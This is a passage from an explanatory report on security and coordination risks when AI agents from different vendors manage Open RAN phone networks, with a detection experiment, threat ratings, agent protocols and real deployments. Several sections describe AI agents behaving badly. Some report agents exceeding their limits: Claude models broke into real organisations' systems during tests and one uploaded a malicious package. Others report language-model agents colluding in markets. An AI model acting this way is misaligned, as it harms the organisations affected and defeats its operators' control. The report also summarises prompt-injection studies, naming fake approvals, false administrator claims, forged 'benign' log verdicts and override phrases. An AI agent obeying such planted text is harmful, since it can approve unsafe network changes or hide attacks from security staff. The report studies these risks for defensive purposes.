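The test used an open-source near-real-time RIC connected to a simulated network with six cells and 50 moving users. The attack raised the average number of users on the attacker's cell from 4.27 to 10.61, an increase of 148.5 percent. (The paper gives this as "248.5% greater", but 248.5 percent is the new figure as a percentage of the old one.) In a test with two attacking cells, one gained 54 percent more users and the other 146 percent, while a neighbouring cell lost half its users.

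The honest companies lose income as a result. The harm to users is less clear, because Aizikovich and colleagues counted users per cell but didn't report their speeds or dropped connections. They also note that a company running all its own cells could face the same attack if somebody tampered with a base station before delivery.

The MARRS detector learns what genuine reports look like. For each cell, one autoencoder compresses the cell's recent figures, including its speed, its number of users and their signal strength. A second autoencoder combines the compressed figures with an average from the other cells and tries to reconstruct the original figures. If the reconstruction is poor, MARRS marks the report as untrusted.

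MARRS caught every false report in the test and was 99.2 percent accurate overall, with an F1 score of 0.978. A simpler autoencoder scored 0.884. Most of the improvement came from training a separate model for each cell, which scored 0.964 without information from the rest of the network.

Judging by these figures, MARRS wrongly flagged about 1 percent of honest reports, which would be a nuisance in a network where thousands of cells report every few seconds. Judging several reports together eliminated the false alarms, but MARRS then missed some false reports. A more serious gap is that the attacker did not try to fool MARRS. A company willing to cheat the traffic-steering software would presumably try to cheat the detector too, perhaps by exaggerating less.

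### Is the threat medium or high?

Riggio criticises the *Open RAN Security Report* (2023), published by a working group of the Quad, a diplomatic partnership between Australia, India, Japan and the United States. According to Riggio, the report rates the threat from rApps as only medium, on the grounds that a compromised rApp would degrade service without causing critical harm.

That describes only one of the report's four ratings. Quad gives rApps a medium rating for service impact, meaning the effect on a single customer's connection. The other three ratings cover how much of the network is affected, how valuable the target is to an attacker, and how exposed it is. Fixed tables then combine the four into an overall risk. Quad rates xApps in the same way:

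| | rApps | xApps |
|---|---|---|
| Service impact | Medium | Medium |
| Scale of impact | High | Medium |
| Combined impact | High | Medium |
| Value to an attacker | High | Medium |
| Exposure | Low | Medium |
| Combined likelihood | Medium | Medium |
| Overall risk | High | Medium |

The overall risk from rApps is therefore high, and Quad lists them among the ten components and interfaces with the most serious risks. The disagreement with Riggio is only about whether "medium" is right for the effect on a single customer.

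Quad chose that rating because RICs and their applications mainly optimise the network, so an attack on them shouldn't cause anything as serious as a dropped connection. The power-saving experiment is consistent with this, but only because the emulated network had a coverage cell that could still serve users of the cells that were switched off. An rApp that can switch off the only cell in a valley can leave users there with no service. A high rating seems more appropriate for applications with that much control, and a medium one for those that only rebalance a busy network.

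Riggio's own two arguments have less evidence. The first is that harm can reinforce itself and outlast the malicious policy. This is plausible wherever a platform retrains its models on recent data. Riggio says the scenario "demonstrates" it, but a scenario can't demonstrate that this happens. The experiment measured only whether biased policies looked unusual, and no model in it learned from their results. An operator that had kept an earlier version of the model could also limit the lasting damage by restoring it.

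The second argument, about privacy, exposes a weakness in Quad's method, even though the inference test doesn't prove much. Service impact depends on what happens to a customer's connection, but an attacker can track a customer's movements without affecting the connection. The scale therefore tends to underrate spying. Adding a separate privacy rating would address this better than raising the service rating.

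Riggio also argues that the usual way of listing threats overlooks applications that misuse permissions they legitimately hold. Quad used that approach, a framework called STRIDE that sorts threats into types such as spoofing and tampering, but its checklist still includes rApps that harm performance "unintentionally or maliciously". It also counts 123 threats connected with unreliable vendors and their applications. It says much less than Riggio about how such harm might develop slowly and go unnoticed.

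Both assessments rest mainly on judgement. Quad says it lacked the data for a numerical estimate, and it assumes that operators already have basic security measures. ETSI's *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), which reproduces the O-RAN ALLIANCE's own analysis, also assesses severity and likelihood separately. Likelihood is harder to judge because every experiment described here gave the attacker the access it needed at the start.

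## What changes when the agents are language models from different suppliers?

The attackers in those experiments needed permission to write to a database, or control of a cell. If the agent is a language model, an attacker may only need to get a sentence into a log that the agent reads. Agents that communicate in ordinary language can also misunderstand each other even without an attack. But their ability to work with text may also help operators resolve conflicts between other controllers.

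### How a language-model agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are programs that fetch measurements, search manuals or change settings. Ericsson explains that the model chooses between tools using a plain-language description of each one.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent why calls are dropping in one district. The software around the model combines this question with the developer's standing instructions and the tool descriptions. The model outputs a request for the handover counters. The software fetches them and adds them to the text, and the model generates its next step from the longer text. That step might be a request for more data, a question to another agent or a request to change a handover threshold.

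*Agentic AI-RAN* (He, Luo et al., 2026) divides this loop for O-RAN into planning, acting, observing and reflecting. A language model or similar system plans about once a minute in the non-real-time RIC, and faster controllers carry out the plan. To deal with interference, for example, the agent could cap the power of the cell causing it, give the affected slice more spectrum and then adjust a handover threshold to spread the load. It checks the result after each step and can undo the step. It stores a record of each decision to consult when a similar problem occurs. In a multi-cell simulation, the system reduced resource use by an average of 8.83 percent across three slices.

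An agent's sequence of steps isn't fixed in advance. This makes the agent more flexible than an xApp with one narrow job, but Ericsson points out that it also makes thorough testing difficult, because testers can't work out every possible sequence.

### What the agent protocols standardise

Two general-purpose protocols handle most of the connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard way to connect a model to tools and data, according to Fierce Network's *The MCP factor*. With MCP, one vendor's agent can query another vendor's alarm database without a custom connector. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents built with different software discover each other's abilities and exchange tasks. Google released it as open source, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it.

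Telecom networks already use both, according to *How telcos are building safe environments for AI agents* by TM Forum, an industry association of operators and their suppliers. TM Forum has also described a live demonstration in which one of its own agents worked with an agent from the operator Vodafone.

MCP and A2A specify the format of a message much more than its meaning. One agent can send another a valid request to "restore service at site 12" even if the two have no shared definition of "restored" and no agreement on who may approve the work. Haiby, in a post for the Linux Foundation's networking arm, argues that general-purpose agent software lacks several things networks need, including tools for complicated network configurations, actions that an operator can stage and reverse, and a way to establish trust between agents from different vendors and countries. The GSMA white paper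 similarly calls for protocols with shared meanings and structured actions.

The most developed response is A2A-T, a telecom extension of A2A. Industry partners released a beta version at a TM Forum event on February 6, 2026, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei to Open Source A2A-T Agent-to-Agent Protocol at MWC 2026* (2026). TM Forum's *Autonomy fails without trust* describes its three parts:

- Task-T gives tasks a fixed structure based on industry standards.
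- Event-T lets agents subscribe to events in other parts of the network.
- Negotiation-T lets agents agree on a target, and on whether they can reach it, before anything happens.

China Mobile and Huawei contributed an open-source implementation called OpenAN, which includes a registry where agents can find each other. In June 2026, agents from seven vendors used OpenAN to resolve a fault that involved both the radio network and the links behind it, without any custom integration. The project team projects that such chains of agents could cut the time to resolve faults by up to 80 percent. China Mobile reports that in a year of commercial operation with A2A-T at the core, the time to handle faults involving several parts of the network fell from hours to minutes. It also reports that recovery time fell by 16.45 percent and the number of dispatches by 22.4 percent. These figures don't separate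 the effect of the protocol from that of the automation around it.

Other companies have started to build on this work. Telecompaper's *Mavenir unveils agentic telecoms layer built to TM Forum spec* reports that the vendor Mavenir's framework complies with the A2A-T specification. *Applicability of A2A to the Network Management* (Lopez, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines how to use the original A2A in networks with several domains. This draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force has co-authors from three European operators, Huawei and Nokia. The operators' alliance NGMN wrote in *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026) that standards bodies, vendors and operators still needed to converge on common interfaces and trust mechanisms.

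### Instructions hidden in network data

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the data as one stream of text. If the data contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it, which is known as prompt injection. Ericsson says the only sure way to prevent it would be to keep instructions and data apart, which the design of language models makes impossible.

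Outsiders can leave such a sentence in many parts of a network. Customers write the text of trouble tickets, and anyone who tries to log in to a server can choose the username recorded in its log. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) favours language-model agents but lists system logs, other vendors' interfaces and data about users' devices as routes for an attack.

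*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with 130 invented network-operations tasks. In 80 of them, a ticket, alert, log or similar document contained an attack. Half of these attacks were crude orders to ignore policy, and the rest were more plausible, such as a fake approval from a manager or an urgent notice from a vendor. The agent had six mock tools, and the main unsafe action was applying a configuration change without real approval.

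Without a defence, three small language models chose an unsafe action in 67.5 percent of the crude attacks and 97.5 percent of the plausible ones. Marking the document as untrusted and telling the model to use it only as evidence cut the overall rate from 82.5 to 18.3 percent. Having the same model review each proposed action without seeing the document cut the rate to 10 percent. A fixed program that compared each change with a separate approval record stopped every unsafe action, but this result follows almost directly from assuming that attackers couldn't alter the record.

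The models had only 7 to 8 billion weights each, and current large models would probably resist many of these attacks. For a multivendor network, the differences between the models may matter more than the averages. When the document was marked as untrusted, Llama3.1-8B acted unsafely 1 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 49 percent. An operator may not know which model a vendor's agent uses, and the vendor could replace it in a routine update. A defence that worked in the operator's tests might then stop working.

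An agent that cannot change settings can still mislead the people who rely on it. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) had GPT-4o-mini analyse synthetic security logs. Each test condition included 120 attack records, with an injected instruction in a field the attacker could control. Telling the model to ignore its previous instructions never got it to label an attack harmless, but falsely claiming to be the security administrator succeeded 68 percent of the time without defences.

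Summaries were easier to corrupt. When the injected text imitated the end of the log followed by a verdict of "benign", 96 percent of the summaries left out the attack, played it down or otherwise accepted the false verdict. Restricting the model to prewritten answer templates reduced this to 38 percent. The summaries rarely used the word "benign", so software that searched only for that word would have missed nearly all the successful attacks.

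These experiments didn't test messages from another vendor's agent, although the fake vendor notices were similar. Such messages could be harder to defend against. Suppose one agent summarises a poisoned ticket and passes the summary to another. The receiving agent can verify who sent the message, but this won't show that a stranger wrote part of it. TM Forum says the structured messages of A2A-T reduce exposure to prompt injection. This is plausible, because a field that accepts only a cell number has no room for a hidden instruction. However, fault reports usually need some free text, and an agent can still request the wrong action in a properly formatted task.

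### A fault report that causes an outage

An unintentional error can spread the same way. Suppose vendor A's agent monitors the links between base stations and the core network, and vendor B's agent manages the cells. A counter shows heavy packet loss on the link to site 12. Vendor A's agent judges a failing link slightly more likely than a faulty counter. It then sends vendor B's agent a report that doesn't mention the possible counter fault: "Site 12 is failing. Move users to other sites."

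The report leaves out the doubt about the counter. Vendor B's agent takes "failing" to mean that the cell itself is about to stop working. It hands over as many users as it can and switches the cell off, even though the link has been fine all along. No other cell reaches the valley behind the hill, so people there can't make calls, including emergency calls.

Once the cell is off, the link carries no traffic, so the counter stops reporting lost packets. Vendor A's agent records that moving users away from site 12 fixed the problem. The next time the counter malfunctions, the agent retrieves this record and recommends the same action with more confidence.

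Ericsson's list of risks in agent systems includes errors that spread from agent to agent and errors that stay in memory and affect later work. Small error rates add up along a chain of agents. If five agents in a row each pass on a correct result 95 percent of the time and none catches another's mistakes, the final result is correct only about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵).

Agents could pass on their uncertainty along with their conclusions. Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G*, attach a confidence score to each prediction of delay:

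C = max(0, 1 − σ/μ)

Here μ is the average predicted delay and σ is its standard deviation. If the average is 10 milliseconds and the standard deviation is 2, the score is 0.8. A low score makes an agent treat the prediction as riskier. The score would help when predictions vary widely, but a broken counter that keeps giving the same wrong figure could still produce a high score.

In the same example, vendor A's agent had no permission to switch off a cell, but vendor B's agent did, and it switched one off because of vendor A's message. Each vendor's access rules worked correctly, but together they gave vendor A's agent an indirect way to shut down a cell. Ericsson warns about this kind of uncoordinated authorisation when an operator combines agents and tools from several providers. To prevent it, somebody has to decide which requests from other agents each agent may act on, and neither vendor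 can decide that for the whole network.

Haiby says A2A-T adds stronger authorisation controls. The runtime demonstrated in June records every exchange between vendors in a log that nobody can alter. In this example, the operator could see from the log that vendor B's agent had acted on vendor A's report, but might not be able to see why vendor A's agent had left its uncertainty out of that report.

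### Miscoordination between agents with the same goal

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures between agents into three types. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to work together. In conflict, they fail to cooperate because their goals differ. In collusion, they cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

The hilltop outage was miscoordination, since both agents were trying to keep users connected. Agents can also miscoordinate when they interpret the same goal differently. For example, an operator might tell them to minimise energy use during off-peak hours. One vendor's model may take "off-peak" to mean midnight to 5 a.m., while another takes it to mean any time when a cell is quieter than usual. Both interpretations are reasonable, but the second vendor's agent could switch off a residential cell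 at 2 p.m. just as the first vendor's agent is sending users there. A fixed format such as Task-T could require the operator to state the hours. But if another language model fills in the form, it may enter hours the operator didn't intend.

*Safety and Risk Pathways in Cooperative Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Nezami, Bano and colleagues, 2025) reports the main telecom experiment on miscoordination. Its five agents planned a solution to an O-RAN problem, chose between plans, allocated resources in outline code, turned the outline into working code and checked the result. Several of them drew on different documents. For example, the planner used standards and research papers, while the coder used the source code of a RIC.

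Each agent could have one of two "personas" (the coder, for example, could be default or minimalist), which gave 32 combinations. The team ran every combination five times on each of five questions. The checking agent's average score (higher is better) rose from 10 in the first run to between 46 and 48 in later ones. Consistency between the outline and the working code averaged 81 to 85 with minimalist coders and 73 to 87 with default coders, whose individual results varied more.

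This is weak evidence about miscoordination. The experiment didn't compare the agents with a single-agent system or with a version in which they all had the same documents, so it can't show how many of the errors came from poor coordination. Many of the lowest scores occurred when the checking agent had the "strict assessor" persona, which may only reflect stricter marking. The paper also reports a median of 1.0 for the first run and a lowest score of 5, which can't both be correct. All five agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so the results are of little use for predicting how models from different suppliers would work together.

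Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' goals and could get worse as the agents become more capable.

### Conflict and collusion

The negotiation study by Chergui and colleagues provides some telecom evidence on conflict. It simulated two agents that had to divide 100 MHz of spectrum and a fixed amount of computing power. One agent represented a broadband slice with a delay limit of 50 milliseconds, and the other represented a slice with a limit of 10 milliseconds. They exchanged offers for up to five rounds. A small language model proposed each offer, and a conventional algorithm then adjusted the numbers.

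The study compared two ways of judging an offer. One used the average predicted delay. The other used conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst cases:

CVaR = E[L | L > VaR]

L is the delay, and VaR is the delay that only a small, chosen share of cases exceeds. Suppose an offer leads to a delay of 8 milliseconds in 95 cases out of 100 and 20 milliseconds in the other five. The average is 8.6 milliseconds, which is within the limit, but the average of the worst 5 percent is 20 milliseconds. Chergui and colleagues looked at only the worst 0.001 percent.

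In 200 negotiations, agents that used the average broke the 10-millisecond limit 11 times, while agents that used CVaR never did. But with CVaR, the energy saved by using fewer resources fell from between 26 and 30 percent to mostly between 2 and 15 percent.

The researchers wrote the averaging rule into the software, so the 11 failures don't show that language models naturally ignore rare events. The paper also reports that the averaging agents exceeded a delay of 7.4 milliseconds only 0.001 percent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with 11 failures in 200 trials. Because both agents ran the same model and followed the same negotiating procedure, the study can't show how competing vendors' products would interact.

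Agents can also reach an agreement that wastes resources. *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues, 2026) found that negotiating agents stuck too closely to their first proposals and reserved far more capacity than they needed. Randomising the first proposals led to energy savings of up to 25 percent.

There appears to be no telecom evidence on collusion between language models. The nearest work, *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (Zai and Berry, 2026), studied numerical agents that learn by trial and error. The agents set prices or customer numbers for wireless providers, some of which share a frequency band. In the paper's model, perfect collusion leads every provider to charge half the highest price any customer would pay. Under perfect price competition, the providers sharing the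 band charge nothing, because the model leaves out their costs. Zai and Berry found that congestion on the shared band could make collusion stronger or weaker, depending on the learning method and on whether providers competed on price or quantity.

Studies of language models in other markets suggest that buying from several suppliers isn't a reliable safeguard against collusion. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers that used different models were not always less prone to collude than sellers that used the same one. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) found that agents kept colluding after the reward for it ended, even when the experimenters told them about the change. While the reward was still in place, replacing one agent didn't help, because the remaining agent and the newcomer began to collude, even when the newcomer ran a different model. Fully wiping the agents'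 memory ended the collusion, but a partial wipe often didn't.

An operator could face a similar problem if vendors' agents bid against each other for spectrum or one vendor's agent checks another's work. Removing the misbehaving agent might not be enough if the other agents kept their memories. Whether this would happen in a phone network is unknown.

### Language models that resolve conflicts

Language models may also be good at finding conflicts. Methods like PACIFISTA need a map of which settings affect which performance indicators, and somebody has to keep it up to date. A language model can read the vendors' descriptions of their applications and suggest possible conflicts missing from the map.

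*Multi-Agentic AI for Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* tested a version of this idea using GPT-5. A "perception" agent reads a profile of each xApp and lists possible conflicts. A "reasoning" agent then chooses a sequence of xApps to meet the operator's goal, and a "refinement" agent corrects the plan using records of earlier failures. The test included 14 fictional xApps. To imitate different vendors, these included two incompatible versions of a traffic-steering product and two of a slicing product. In four scenarios, the system had to meet two to seven goals without causing a conflict.

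The paper reports an improvement of more than 70 percent in accuracy and a reduction of more than 95 percent in "reasoning cost". Both figures depend heavily on the baselines, most of which were reduced versions of the same system:

| Version tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Full system with GPT-5 | Perfect accuracy in all four scenarios |
| One agent doing all the work | Perfect accuracy, but more attempts |
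| No perception agent | Perfect accuracy, but more attempts |
| No refinement agent | Fell short in two scenarios |
| Full system with GPT-4o | Among the least accurate |
| Same planning, but policies deployed first come, first served | Among the least accurate |

A single GPT-5 agent also found every correct answer, so the accuracy gain can apply only to the weaker baselines. The comparison with GPT-4o suggests that the choice of model mattered more than the division into three agents. The team did not test the system against PACIFISTA, QACM or any other method that doesn't use a language model.

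The cost figure comes from the first scenario, in which the full system needed 2 attempts and the single agent needed 49. In the fourth scenario, which had all seven goals, they needed 5 and 10. The paper counts attempts, but each attempt by the full system involves three agents. If each agent calls the model once, the full system made 15 calls there and the single agent made 10. The single agent also needed far more attempts in the simplest scenario than in the most complex one, which suggests that chance played a large part.

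A bigger problem for practical use is that each test continued until the system reached an answer the researchers had prepared in advance, up to a limit of 50 attempts. An operator would have no prepared answer, so it would need another way to tell whether a given plan was safe to use. The system also relies on the vendors' profiles of their xApps. An inaccurate profile could hide a conflict, and because profiles are text, a malicious vendor could use one for prompt injection.

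The experiment does show that a capable language model can find combinations of applications that avoid known types of conflict. An operator could use such a model to draft proposals for engineers or a simulator to check, so that a wrong suggestion would waste some time but not disrupt phone calls.

### Who controls the shared layer

If agents from many vendors communicate through one system, the operator may come to depend on that system's supplier. Daws (2026) argues in *AI agent libraries risk becoming telecom's new OSS trap* that the lock-in risk lies in the "bus" that connects the agents, not in the AI model. (OSS, or operations support systems, are the software operators use to run their networks.) The analyst Stephen Saunders makes a similar case about Huawei's role in the A2A-T protocol in a Fierce Network opinion piece, *The biggest news at DTW was a protocol most people missed*.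 He thinks the protocol could become the control layer for networks of agents, and that if enough operators adopt it, Huawei's competitors may have to follow.

A2A-T's openness counts against this view. Its code is open source, it is compatible with the original A2A, and any vendor can build on it, as Mavenir has. An operator unhappy with one implementation could in principle switch to another.

But a working system contains much more than a protocol. The registry determines which agents the others can find. A shared knowledge base defines terms such as "degraded", and the orchestration software holds the operator's approved procedures. The agents' memories may contain years of records about which repairs worked. An operator could replace a language model in an afternoon and still need months to move all of this to another supplier's software. Saunders and Daws don't measure how much time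 or money such a move takes, and most operators haven't used these systems long enough to find out.

The supplier of the shared layer would also have unusual power over the other vendors. It could list its own agents first in the registry, or define a term to suit its own products. An operator can limit this power by running the registry itself and keeping its procedures and records in a format that other software can read. The operator would then have to protect the layer too, because an attacker who controlled it could influence every agent in the network. *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* warns that a protocol for sharing context across the radio, transport and core networks could let a single prompt injection at the edge spread through all three.

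## What has happened in live networks so far?

A prompt injection that spreads across a whole phone network is still hypothetical. Nearly all the harm that researchers have measured occurred in simulators, emulators and small laboratory networks, partly because few operators have yet given outside suppliers' agents much to do in live networks.

### Operators that run outside applications

At least three large operators have announced third-party applications on their commercial networks. By February 2025, Verizon was using Samsung's energy-saving rApp on a RIC from the chip company Qualcomm, according to *Verizon fires up Open RAN ambitions with Qualcomm Dragonwing RIC* (Sbeglia Nin, 2025).

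In July 2025, AT&T and Ericsson announced that an outside developer's rApp had made changes to AT&T's live network, using Ericsson's platform and the R1 interface (Ericsson, *AT&T deploys first third-party rApp on live production network*, 2025). They didn't name the developer or specify the changes. They called this a world first, although Verizon's announcement came five months earlier. The claim may depend on not counting Samsung as a third party, since Samsung also supplies base station software to Verizon.

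The third operator is Rakuten Mobile in Japan. In February 2026, Rakuten Symphony (2026) announced that RIC applications were running across Rakuten Mobile's whole network, including rApps from outside companies. It named two partners, AirHop Communications and Future Connections, but didn't say how many rApps there were or what each one controls. Rakuten Symphony sells the platform and belongs to the same group as the operator, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the deployment as a success.

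All three announcements concern rApps, and none describes a third-party xApp in commercial service. Most of the conflict experiments used xApps, so their results may be more relevant to problems operators could face later than to those they face now.

The number of available products is a poor guide to how many are in use. Ericsson's directory listed more than 60 rApps when AT&T deployed its first one. *AT&T Advances Open RAN Readiness* (Soni, 2026), a March progress report by an AT&T vice president, mentioned that first deployment but no others.

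### Open networks with one main supplier

An operator can buy equipment with open interfaces and still get nearly all of it from one company. Attwood, Yigit and Gabriel surveyed 50 large operators between March and May 2026 for *Open Network Index* (2026). Seventeen had deployed some form of Open RAN. Twelve had bought a single-vendor version from an established equipment maker, and four had a multivendor version, the same share as in 2025. The consultancy Analysys Mason ran the survey with Dell, which sells hardware for open networks and would have little reason to understate their progress.

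AT&T's network shows how the word "open" can mislead. According to Sbeglia Nin, in *AT&T, Ericsson, 1Finity make first Open RAN call with third-party radios*, AT&T awarded Ericsson a $14 billion Open RAN contract in December 2023, and Ericsson leads the work on all the major network layers under that contract. By March 2026, more than half of AT&T's traffic ran on what Soni calls "open-capable" hardware, meaning equipment that can support open architectures over time. As evidence that AT&T has mixed suppliers, Soni cites a completed call on the commercial network that used Ericsson's baseband equipment and another company's radios.

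Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE and Samsung held 96 percent of the market for radio access equipment in the first half of 2026 (Shabeer, 2026, *Ericsson vs Nokia vs Huawei vs Samsung vs ZTE*). RCR Wireless News' *Open vRAN momentum builds in APAC* reports that Japan's Rakuten runs the world's largest network of open, software-based base stations. Two other Japanese operators have early commercial versions, but trials are still under way in India, Indonesia, South Korea and Vietnam. *Tuesday (telco diary)* (Blackman, 2026) describes Open RAN as shifting from its promise of more suppliers towards standard interfaces.

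Operators mix vendors more in core networks. Attwood and colleagues found that 73 percent of 5G cores of the newest type used more than one vendor, up from 54 percent a year earlier. Most research on conflicts between vendors' agents therefore concerns the part of the network where operators have been slower to mix vendors.

This limits how many networks face the problem today, but the number could grow quickly. An operator with open interfaces can add another company's rApp without replacing any radios, as AT&T did.

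### What agents may do without approval

Some applications already act on their own. Verizon's energy-saving rApp switches cells, or some of their transmission paths, off and on as traffic crosses a threshold. Verizon reported average energy savings of 15 percent in field tests, according to TelecomTV's *Verizon adds AI smarts with Qualcomm’s RIC*. It is unclear whether the rApp can switch off the only cell covering an area, which matters more for safety than the average saving.

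*How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations* (van der Lande, Nichiforov and Lam, 2026) quotes an engineering manager at a large North American operator on similar automation. When a site fails, software tilts the antennas of neighbouring cells to fill the gap, and the manager said "we just let it run". The manager didn't say who made the software.

Van der Lande and colleagues also surveyed 50 large operators in January 2026, in work that Ericsson commissioned. On a scale of network autonomy that goes up to Level 5, 58 percent of operators placed themselves at Level 2, or partial autonomy, and 14 percent at Level 3. These ratings describe an operator's automation as a whole, so a Level 2 operator could still have individual functions that run without supervision.

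Just over half of the operators expect to reach Level 3 within two years, and 94 percent plan to use AI agents to coordinate several rApps by then. Such forecasts deserve some scepticism. In 2024, 41 percent of the operators in Analysys Mason's separate survey on open networks expected to have more than three vendors in their 5G core by 2027, but none of those surveyed in 2026 had that many.

A move to subscription licensing for rApps may matter sooner. In the Ericsson-commissioned survey, 72 percent of operators expected it to become the main licensing model. Vendors could then update their models continually, and operators' acceptance tests would go out of date more often. Many operators still rely on vendors to develop and manage their automation, so they may know little about how it works.

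Language-model agents mostly have less freedom. *Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) reports that operators are deploying agents to analyse data, find faults and recommend actions, and that letting them carry out decisions alone is a longer-term aim. In an interview for *Telia's path to building trust in multi-agent telecom networks* (Pearce, 2026), a manager at the Nordic operator Telia says the company is at an early stage with multi-agent systems and started with simple ones.

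RCR Wireless News' *Deutsche Telekom’s OpenAI partnership has scaled from pilot to full production* (2026) describes AI as embedded in Deutsche Telekom's real-time network management. The operator also gets early access to OpenAI's research models, including alpha versions. The article doesn't establish whether those early versions run in the network, or whether any model can change a setting without an engineer's approval.

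*Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale* (Tomás, 2026) reports that Ericsson had around 15 customers using AI in their radio networks in September 2026. That figure combines live deployments with trials, so it doesn't show how many were live deployments.

### Published flaws in RIC software

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of known software flaws, includes several in O-RAN SC's open-source near-real-time RIC. In CVE-2023-41627, the software that carries messages within the RIC didn't check who had sent it a routing table, so an attacker could send a forged one and potentially redirect messages between xApps and the rest of the platform. In CVE-2023-41628, an attacker could crash part of the RIC by incorrectly starting the exchange of messages with a base station. The base station should keep serving phones after such a crash,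 so forged routing could be more serious.

Riggio looked for catalogue entries that matched the four threats from third-party rApps. The supply-chain threat and movement between rApps had matches in build tools and in the general-purpose software that runs and separates applications. Policy manipulation and data removal had no rApp-specific entries. Riggio attributes this to researchers having studied the non-real-time RIC much less closely than the more mature near-real-time RIC. Riggio expects more entries as operators deploy more non-real-time RICs.

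This explanation is plausible, but there is probably another reason. The catalogue records software flaws, and an rApp may be able to misuse its permissions without exploiting one. More scrutiny would reveal more coding errors but might never produce many entries for this kind of harm.

The catalogue also can't show how often attackers succeed, because it lists flaws that somebody has found, whether or not anyone has used them against a phone company.

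### Two outages that began with configuration changes

Networks can fail nationwide without any AI agent being involved. On 22 February 2024, an AT&T employee added a misconfigured piece of equipment to the network during routine overnight maintenance. The network then entered a protective mode and automatically disconnected every device. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, found in *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage* (2024) that the outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked over 92 million calls, and that more than 25,000 calls to the emergency number 911 failed.

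AT&T took about two hours to reverse the change, but full recovery took at least 12 hours because so many devices tried to reconnect at once. An operator that plans to undo an agent's mistakes could face the same delay between reversing a change and restoring service.

The Canadian operator Rogers had a similar failure in July 2022. Its staff removed a filter from some routers, which then sent more routing information to the core network than it could handle. The core failed, and more than 12 million customers lost service, many for about a day. The consultancy Xona Partners reviewed the outage for Canada's regulator in *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability Following the 8 July 2022 Outage* (2024).

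The change was the sixth stage of a seven-stage upgrade. Rogers had initially rated the work as high risk, but an algorithm reduced that to low after the earlier stages succeeded. Those successes were little evidence that the sixth stage was safe, because it changed something different. An operator could make the same mistake by giving an agent more freedom after months of good results on easier tasks.

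Although neither outage was an AI failure, they show how automation can make a human error worse, either by spreading its effects or by making a dangerous change look routine.

None of the operators, vendors and analysts cited above reports an outage caused by a network AI agent. That is only weak evidence that no such outage has happened, because most of them were announcing products or describing plans, not reporting failures.

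In November 2026, a series of technology outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, among others, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. No evidence tied the outages to one another or to an AI agent. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, 2026) did report an indirect connection to AI in one case, where the US director of national intelligence attributed the security agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

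### Agents that exceeded their limits elsewhere

Outside telecoms, agents are confirmed to have entered systems they should have left alone. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

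Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these cases. It still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real.

The comparison with phone networks has limits. These models were in hacking tests, where breaking into systems was the task, and an energy-saving rApp with a small numerical model couldn't do anything similar. The cases are more relevant to language-model agents with general-purpose tools, and to how operators test them. An operator might try out an agent on a digital copy of its network and tell it that nothing there is real. If somebody has left a connection to the live network open, the agent may keep acting as though it were in a test. The operator needs to block that connection, because it can't count on the agent to notice the mistake and stop.

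The uploaded package also suggests a less direct risk, because vendors build xApps and rApps with software from public repositories. A test at an unrelated company could in principle contaminate a network product this way, though Anthropic's account doesn't show that this happened.

Pearce also mentions an AI system that got into an Australian government portal after its initial request was denied. The case is a reminder for operators to check what else an agent can reach after the platform refuses a request.

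### How much a clean record would prove

Even a complete record with no outages caused by agents would provide limited reassurance, because operators haven't run these applications for long. Suppose such outages happen at random, at an average rate of λ per operator per year. The chance of seeing none in T years of operation is

P(0) = e^(−λT)

If Verizon, AT&T and Rakuten had all run their applications continuously since announcing them, they would have had about four years of combined operation by December 2026. If serious outages happened at a rate of 0.75 a year per operator, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in that time. A record with no serious outages would therefore rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, only rates higher than about one per operator every 16 months. The uncertainty is even greater than this, because nobody outside these companies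 knows how long the applications ran or how much they controlled.

Smaller failures may never become public. At the time of the AT&T outage, the FCC's main reporting threshold for mobile networks was an outage of at least 30 minutes that could affect 900,000 user-minutes, or 30,000 people losing service for half an hour. If energy-saving software wrongly switched off a cell with 200 users for half an hour, it would affect only 6,000 user-minutes. The FCC also kept the reports it received confidential by default. Operators and vendors have little reason to publish small failures, especially when they are promoting the product involved.

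Even the operator may not learn the cause. In Riggio's scenario, the slice's slow degradation looked like the effect of ordinary growth in demand. Riggio also found that the open-source non-real-time RIC uses the same type of request to create a policy and to change one, which makes changes harder to audit separately. The RIC also doesn't have to log each delivery of data to an rApp, so an engineer investigating a leak months later might have no record of what the rApp received.

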